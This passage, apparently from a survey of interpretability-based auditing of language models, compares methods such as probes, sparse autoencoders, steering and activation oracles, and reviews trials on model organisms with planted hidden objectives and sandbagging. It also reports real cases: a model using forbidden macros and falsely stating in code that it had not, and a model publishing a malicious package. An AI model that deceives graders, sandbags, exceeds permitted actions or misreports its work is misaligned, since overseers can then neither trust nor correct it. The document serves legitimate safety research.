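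The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature in use. Whoever trains the autoencoder balances the two by choosing the penalty's weight, λ. According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a higher λ produces a sparser list of features but a worse reconstruction.

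The penalty also makes training favour an autoencoder that slightly understates the strength of its features. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an activation consists of feature A at strength 1 and feature B at strength 2, each direction has length 1, and λ is 0.1. A perfect reconstruction has no error and a penalty of 0.1 × 3, so the loss is 0.3. If the encoder gives B a strength of only 1.95, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.295, so the loss drops to 0.2975. Gao and colleagues avoid this by removing the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. This "TopK" version is still in use, for example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which examines how language models reason.

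Features come without labels. Researchers usually read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, or ask a language model to guess. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model that writes a label from the feature's direction, with no example texts. Labels can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits these cases and scored highly on an automatic test of labels, even though it also covers many phrases that do not activate the feature.

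Most of the computing power an autoencoder needs goes into training it. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Once the autoencoder is trained, an auditor who can read the model's activations can run it with little computing power. It supports claims that a particular feature was active at a particular point, but those claims are only as reliable as the feature's label.

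### Tracing circuits through features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects active features to show how they led to the output, which a list of those features does not show. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder reads the activations going into an MLP and predicts what comes out, instead of rebuilding the activations it reads as an autoencoder does, so it can stand in for the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.

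The next step is to build a "replacement model" in which transcoder features take the place of the MLPs. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original model found easy. To study one particular prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

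effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × connection strength from s to t

For instance, a feature for the word "Digital" might have an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the letter D. It would contribute 1 to that feature. If another feature contributed −0.3, the total would be 0.7, and the letter feature would become active if its threshold were lower than that. (The numbers are again illustrations.)

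An attribution graph shows features as points and their effects as arrows. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this completion has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the correct initial and ends at the output "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, which somebody has to interpret.

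The replacement model might also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. To check, the researchers strengthen or weaken a feature's direction in the original model and see whether its other features and its output change as the graph predicts. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Kamath and colleagues later developed a way to add this explanation to the graph.

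Circuit tracing supports the most detailed kind of claim, an account of the steps that produced one output on one prompt. It requires the model's full weights, and training the transcoder is expensive. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers who study smaller models with open weights can use a free library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that the library covers small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and that the research group EleutherAI has released a separate one. Having two independent versions helps standardisation because people can check whether both give the same graph.

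### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. One way to find a direction is to give the model two matched prompts that differ in a single respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers did this with a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe that work and give this formula for a similar experiment:

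new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, and the bars mean a vector's length. The strength α is the size of the change as a proportion of the original activation's length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With a direction of (0, 2) and a strength of 0.1, the formula adds 0.5 to the second number and gives (3, 4.5).

An auditor could use steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The auditor would steer the activations away from the "testing" direction and run the behavioural test again. If the model then behaved worse, its first result would deserve less trust. But strong steering can make a model incoherent, so the auditor would also need to steer in a random direction at the same strength and compare the results. In the Opus 4.6 audit, a steering strength of about 0.1 usually left the model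 coherent.

A successful steering experiment shows that changing this direction changes the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. Steering requires permission to alter activations and takes little more compute than running the model as usual.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also look for what a stage of training changed. The simplest method runs the same text through both versions of the model and subtracts:

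change = activation after training − activation before training

This works when the later version started from the earlier one. Two models trained separately might use the same position in the vector for unrelated things, and then the difference would mean very little.

Patching tests causation more directly. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher gives both models the same input and copies activations from the specialised model into the base model it came from. If the base model then behaves like the specialised one, the copied activations carry the effect of the training. The paper's main method copies weights instead, to find where the model stores the change.

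The auditor needs access to both versions, so the developer must have kept the old one. These comparisons support claims only about what the training changed. They would miss a hidden objective that the model already had before the final stage of training if that stage did not change it.

### Describing activations in ordinary language

The newest methods use one language model to describe the activations of another. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) names activation oracles and natural language autoencoders as representative examples. Activation oracles appear to be more widely used, judging by how many research groups trained or tested them in 2026.

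An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one in four steps:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and save its activations from one layer, usually about halfway through the model.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
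3. Early in the oracle's own computation, add each saved activation to the oracle's activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step uses the steering formula with a strength of 1, where h is the oracle's activation and v is the saved activation. The oracle is therefore in effect steered by the activation it has to describe.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and researchers train a small set of extra weights on top. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds, which were questions about the instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks where the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

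These examples all have known answers. An auditor wants to ask questions whose answers nobody knows, and has to hope that the training carries over. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether it does on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on risky financial advice, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle identified the subject of the training even though the prompt was innocuous.

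Other researchers have turned the oracle's answer into a number. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and compares the logits of the two answers. It then repeats the question with the options reversed, in case the oracle favours the last one. Two auditors can compare such numbers more easily than sentences.

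The term "activation oracle" covers several designs. Karvonen and colleagues take activations from one layer of the target model and insert them near the start of the oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of the target and inserts them at the corresponding layers of the oracle. A rule that required only "an activation oracle test" would therefore leave much of the test's design unspecified.

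An oracle's answer is best treated as a lead, because the oracle does not show how it reached the answer and the question itself may suggest a plausible one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's written confidence is not much help in judging its answer either.

Using an oracle requires only the target's activations, but training one normally requires a copy of the target model. Outside auditors would therefore need the weights or have to rely on an oracle supplied by the developer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) might avoid this problem with a single decoder that reads activations from several different models. The decoder learns from saved activations but needs an adapter to translate them. If this worked on frontier models, auditors could use the same decoder on every company's model.

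A natural language autoencoder does not need a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an English description takes the place of the list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the system from two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

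fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If those two errors were 0.3 and 1, the fraction would be 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude so that the descriptions start out in English. The finished descriptions still contain false details, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and check important findings by other means. In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse instead. They then rebuilt an activation from each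 version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

Natural language autoencoders can also describe how training changed a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied them to the difference between original models and versions trained to hide a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases. They also found that an autoencoder can often be reused after light retraining of the target model, which would save money if auditors had to check every update.

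Training a verbaliser takes much more compute than training an oracle. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or about 576 GPU-hours. Once trained, the verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read.

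### The methods compared

The cost ratings in this table are rough judgements. For methods that involve training a separate network, "access" includes what that training normally requires.

| Method | Access | Cost | Output | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Read activations | Low, given labelled texts | A score for each text | The activations contain information about this concept |
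| Activation patching | Read and overwrite activations | One run for each component tested | A score for each component | This component affects the output on prompts of this kind |
| Sparse autoencoder | Read activations from a very large amount of text | High to train, low to use | A list of active features | This feature was active at this point |
| Circuit tracing | Full weights | High to train, and each graph takes time to interpret | A graph of features and their effects | These steps led to this output on this prompt |
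| Steering | Read and overwrite activations | Low | A change in behaviour | Changing this direction changes the behaviour |
| Before-and-after comparison | Activations from both versions, and the ability to overwrite them for patching | Low, plus the cost of interpreting the result | A difference vector or a patching score | Training changed this part of the model's internals |
| Activation oracle | Read activations, plus a copy of the model for training | Moderate to train, low to use | An answer to a question | The activations may contain this information, which needs checking by another method |
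| Natural language autoencoder | Read activations, plus copies of the model for training | High to train and to use | A description in English | The model may be representing this theme, which needs checking by another method |

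## What have these methods found in audits and trials?

Researchers usually test auditing methods on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models they have trained to have a hidden behaviour. They give such a model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is, and compare auditors who have tools for examining the model's internals with auditors who do not. Most of the evidence comes from these exercises. The rest comes mainly from developers' audits of their own products, where nobody knows beforehand which hidden behaviours, if any, the model has.

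### The hidden-objective exercise

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first gave the model invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe still had to find the motive behind it.

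*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams took part without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three could examine both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite the result as evidence for interpretability. But the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, and the training data contained the invented documents. The exercise is therefore good evidence that deep access helps auditors, but much weaker evidence of how much interpretability contributed. It also involved only one model and four teams.

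In later work on the same model, Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave some of them a sparse autoencoder. These agents succeeded only when the autoencoder's own training text included the invented documents, so the autoencoder may have worked mostly as a way to search for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on general text. The sparse autoencoder's features matched individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none matched the idea of reward-model bias, and they did not reliably raise the agents' success rate. The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate even for agents that had no training data to search. Noqta, a Tunisian website, reports that agents succeeded in 12–15% of runs with this tool and under 3% without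 it.

Some details of that audit make the gain look more fragile. The researchers had to extend the grading rules to give credit for evidence found in the model's internals, because the earlier rules had favoured evidence from training data. Two of them checked the new grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand. The choice of layer also mattered. When the researchers trained the natural language autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately, so the autoencoder was close to a distraction for them.

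### Comparing tools on 56 models

A single model is a narrow basis for judging a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues, largely from Anthropic and its fellows programme, built a benchmark of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations when asked about AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they were trained to show it and how they were trained not to confess to it.

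The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and in most runs also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a helper model to write many text fragments, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All five internal tools did worse than these three. Steering the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered model often reported faults it did not have and the agent investigated them.

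Whether internal tools helped at all depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of the internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples of not confessing | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Examples of not confessing | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
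| Documents describing the behaviour | The same, plus a penalty for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | The same, plus a penalty for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

Internal tools still helped a lot in some cases. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In its easiest version, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that use only prompts.

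The failures often came from the agent rather than the tool. In one case the autoencoder surfaced features for competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheats on programming tests, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent might make better use of the same features, though it might also write better prompts.

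*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Researchers planted three objectives in each of two open models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for ancient Greek astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They could identify each objective from sparse autoencoder features, and suppressing those features cut the planted behaviour from 100% of responses to none, which is strong evidence that the features played a causal role. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that did not, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know which prompts trigger it.

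Planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme outside the big developers. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They tried to detect each quirk with activation oracles, steering and two ways of translating activations into likely words.

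The tools' success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. Most published exercises add the quirk in a short round of extra training at the end. The tools often found less when Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data, and generally much less when a model learned it by imitating another model's answers. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They do suggest that a tool's benchmark score partly depends on how the benchmark's models were trained.

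### Probes for deception

The most impressive results in this field come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research study. The probes had to distinguish honest answers from strategically deceptive ones in scenarios where a model had something to conceal. Seth and Sankarapu report AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of honest text.

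The researchers set that threshold on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which is probably easier to tell apart from lying than, say, a story about a liar. They concluded that probes were promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence. A 1% false alarm rate is also high when a developer scans many answers. If 1,000 out of a million answers are deceptive, the probe would catch about 970 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real.

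Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested probes of this kind in a blind contest. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, and a regulator who relies on capability tests would want to detect it. The researchers all work at the UK AI Security Institute or FAR.AI, a research non-profit, except one at Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two had been trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the blue team.

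The auditing team classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged that all three honest models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and that Cedar, a sandbagger the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model's answers, was honest. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the team, because a weak but honest model also makes strange mistakes.

The deception probes had flagged Cedar, which scored high on many different tests and more consistently than any other model. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. It had some reason for doubt, since the red team had trained two of the models to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off false alarms. A third model, which was honest, looked suspicious only because the team had compared its scores with a small sample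 of ordinary conversation. It no longer did when the researchers later used a larger and more varied sample.

The team's own checks worked better. The team told each model to sandbag on purpose to see whether the probe's score would rise. For Oak, the other sandbagger, it did not, so the team discarded that probe. Analysis after the game confirmed that this was right.

The blue team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models. Training Cedar repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. The team then identified Cedar with confidence, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try the method on the kind of test where Oak was hiding its ability. The same training also improved some honest models, including one by 10 percentage points on a science test, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor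 and colleagues recommend this training for now as a way to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. It requires permission to retrain the model, but not an understanding of its internals.

The contest had only one blue team and ten models, counting an easier practice round, which is too few to give reliable error rates. The red team also designed its models to defeat these particular auditors. The contest is therefore a fair test of whether auditors can catch a dishonest developer, but it may underestimate how well they would find problems that an honest developer's training produced by accident.

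### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. Classifiers built from a small number of autoencoder features could do well on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Performance on unfamiliar prompts matters more to a regulator, since users who want to get around a filter will write prompts that its developers did not expect.

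Other groups have had similar trouble. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model when results were averaged over the 14 behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left the method out of their main results. After the sandbagging game, Taylor's group tried it on the five models and found some suspicious features, but could not say whether these would have helped a blue team that did not already know the answer.

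The DeepMind task suits probes because the researchers had labelled examples of the concept they wanted to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such examples, and sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in that setting. The DeepMind result therefore does not justify a standard that requires probes instead of sparse autoencoders, although for detecting a known problem a probe takes fewer resources and has so far been more accurate.

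### Behaviours that nobody planted

Auditors of real models want to explain behaviour that arose by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test for this from real conversations with chatbots. In one, a user asks the open model Gemma to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma gives the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the two inputs are renamed a and b, so the original names evidently misled it.

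The researchers collected many such cases with an automated pipeline. They gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They ran the edited prompts to get the correct answers. Some agents had only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the model that had produced the behaviour.

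None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for both target models in the main experiment and for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. The agents took the tools' output into account, but while it sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, at other times it misled them, and the two effects cancelled out.

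Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A planted secret shows up in the activations as something foreign, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever does not belong. In the randomNum case, nothing in the activations is foreign. They contain the names of the inputs and the wrong range, both of which the agent can already see, but the agent still needs to learn that one caused the other. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated this causal link outright for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

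This is probably the most important negative result so far, and most of its authors work for Anthropic, which developed one of the tools. The researchers allowed tools that read activations but not tools that change them, because an agent that could intervene would in effect be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against activation patching or steering. It also covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anyone who can query the model can try such an edit, so nobody needs an internal tool in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with known answers is still a bad sign for questions without them.

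### Audits of models before release

Outsiders can check the work done in the exercises on open-weight models. Almost all the evidence about Claude's internals comes from Anthropic, some of it in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Google's probes on Gemini screen users' requests rather than audit the model.

Anthropic's best-known case appears in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed activation directions associated with recognising a test, then reran behavioural tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some of them, so the original results were probably too favourable.

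At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. On ordinary coding work, this happened in 2 of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the researchers treated a rate of about 5% as background noise. Ten of 16 evaluations exceeded that rate, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test. Noqta reports rates of about 16% on a test of destructive coding actions, 26% on a coding benchmark, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

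Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. The measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. This makes it fairly convincing for comparing two tests or two models, but it does not work as an absolute rate. In a scenario where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 samples mostly missed the relevant sentences.

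The tool also helped to trace faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, sometimes before any plausible clue in the prompt. Researchers then looked for and found training examples with questions translated into English but answers left untranslated. When a calculation tool was rigged to return 492, the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this explanation of what might look like deception.

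The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case. The task instructions prohibited macros, which are short scripts that automate a series of steps. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its visible output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

It is hard to know how much these cases depended on the tool. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published examples, including the answers in Russian, in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from just a description of the behaviour. They also note that the interpretability results in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 mostly concern questions with no known answer, and that most are hedged.

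### The September 2026 incident assessment

Anthropic's investigation of how its models broke into real systems during security tests is the clearest example of internal evidence being used in an accident inquiry. The central question was whether the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. In July, Anthropic said they apparently did, because they repeatedly said so in their written reasoning. In September, it withdrew that claim and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

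Anthropic changed its mind mainly because of experiments on behaviour. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Anthropic showed the evidence from that incident, one item at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original route to publishing the package only when it received an explicit message that the system was live and on the public internet.

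Anthropic then examined the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic gives no comparison rate for the autoencoder result, which matters because these descriptions often contain false details.

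The descriptions also suggested that the model was making excuses. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless, 103 consistently produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the description may only summarise the text. A second model, which Anthropic uses internally, allowed a better comparison. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and in none of the answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

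Anthropic calls the internal evidence about Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than the interpretability results, because researchers have more experience interpreting that reasoning and those answers. The finding of biased and reckless behaviour would stand without the internal evidence. The internal evidence added some reason to doubt the model's sincerity, a question that rereading the transcript could not have settled.

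The pre-release audit of Mythos 5 included interpretability tools, but Anthropic says its auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing had never included a security exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signals about whether the target was real. Interpretability tools can only read what a model computes on the inputs it is given, so they have the same limitation as behavioural tests. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR and has published the Mythos 5 transcript, though outsiders cannot repeat the internal measurements from the transcript alone.

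## How far can an interpretability result be trusted?

The two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism both examined a small neural network trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. The network received two permutations of five items and had to output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

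Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network looks up a matrix (a grid of numbers) for each of the two input permutations, multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. Their theory predicted patterns in the output scores, two of which accounted for 84.8% of the variation. Keeping only those two patterns reduced the network's error by 70%.

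Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of this kind and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one very simple case. They argued that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 4 first. Each neuron then helps rule out one possibility, such as item 1 ending up in fifth place, until only the right answer is left. To test this, they changed the neurons, which normally output zero for negative inputs, to output the absolute value of every input. If the coset account is right, only whether the input is zero matters, so the change should do no harm. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the error fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

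In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of points, and that this structure produces both the matrix patterns and the cosets. Later work, such as *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), treats the two accounts as unified. Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in method, but the findings of Wu, Jaburi and colleagues suggest a simpler cause. Each team correctly described part of the network and took it for the whole.

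Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations more strictly by turning each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network faster than trying every input. The program allows for any mismatch between the explanation and the real network, so a poor explanation gives a low guarantee. On 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half, and the team claims to understand only about half of the networks. They also repeated Stander's alterations on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, and the results were in the same direction as before, so an explanation can pass tests based on such alterations and still be wrong.

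All this happened in a network with one hidden layer, on a task that mathematicians fully understand, with few enough inputs to try them all. Nobody has these advantages with a frontier model. Researchers have since documented several ways that explanations can go wrong, mostly in much smaller models.

### Explanations that fail on new data

Researchers often simplify a model before they try to explain it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. They trained small language models to match brackets, as in "([])", and then compressed the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the model attends to. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns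 the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A second simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in the training data. Anyone who studied only the simplified models would have underestimated the original in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

Circuits have a similar problem. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four simple tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They looked for a circuit for each version in three models with up to about 8 billion parameters, then tested whether circuits for two versions of a task could replace each other. Only 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions, while 86 worked in one direction and seven in neither.

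In one of these tasks, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in a particular box. Rai and colleagues score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers by itself. A circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An auditor who finds the circuit behind a model's refusals on one set of prompts therefore can't assume that the same circuit handles refusals on other prompts.

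High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism either. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with arithmetic, the usual method returned one circuit, which scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit they found with arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the model evidently did the two tasks differently. The combined circuit was mostly the two separate circuits joined together, which could not be seen from its scores.

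### Patching effects that do not show the cause

Some versions of activation patching copy only one direction within a component's activations rather than the full activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the model's answer through a route the model does not normally use.

Suppose a component has two activations. The first differs between a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, but later layers don't use it. The second could switch the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but it is 0 on both prompts, so it has no effect.

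| Run | First activation (ignored later) | Second activation (can change the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt, patched along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

The prompts differ along the diagonal direction (1, 1), but only because the first activation differs. A researcher who patches along this direction makes up the difference by adding 1 to both activations, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second activation is now on, and the model answers "Paris". The researcher would conclude that the model gets the landmark's identity from this component, although the component normally has no influence on the answer.

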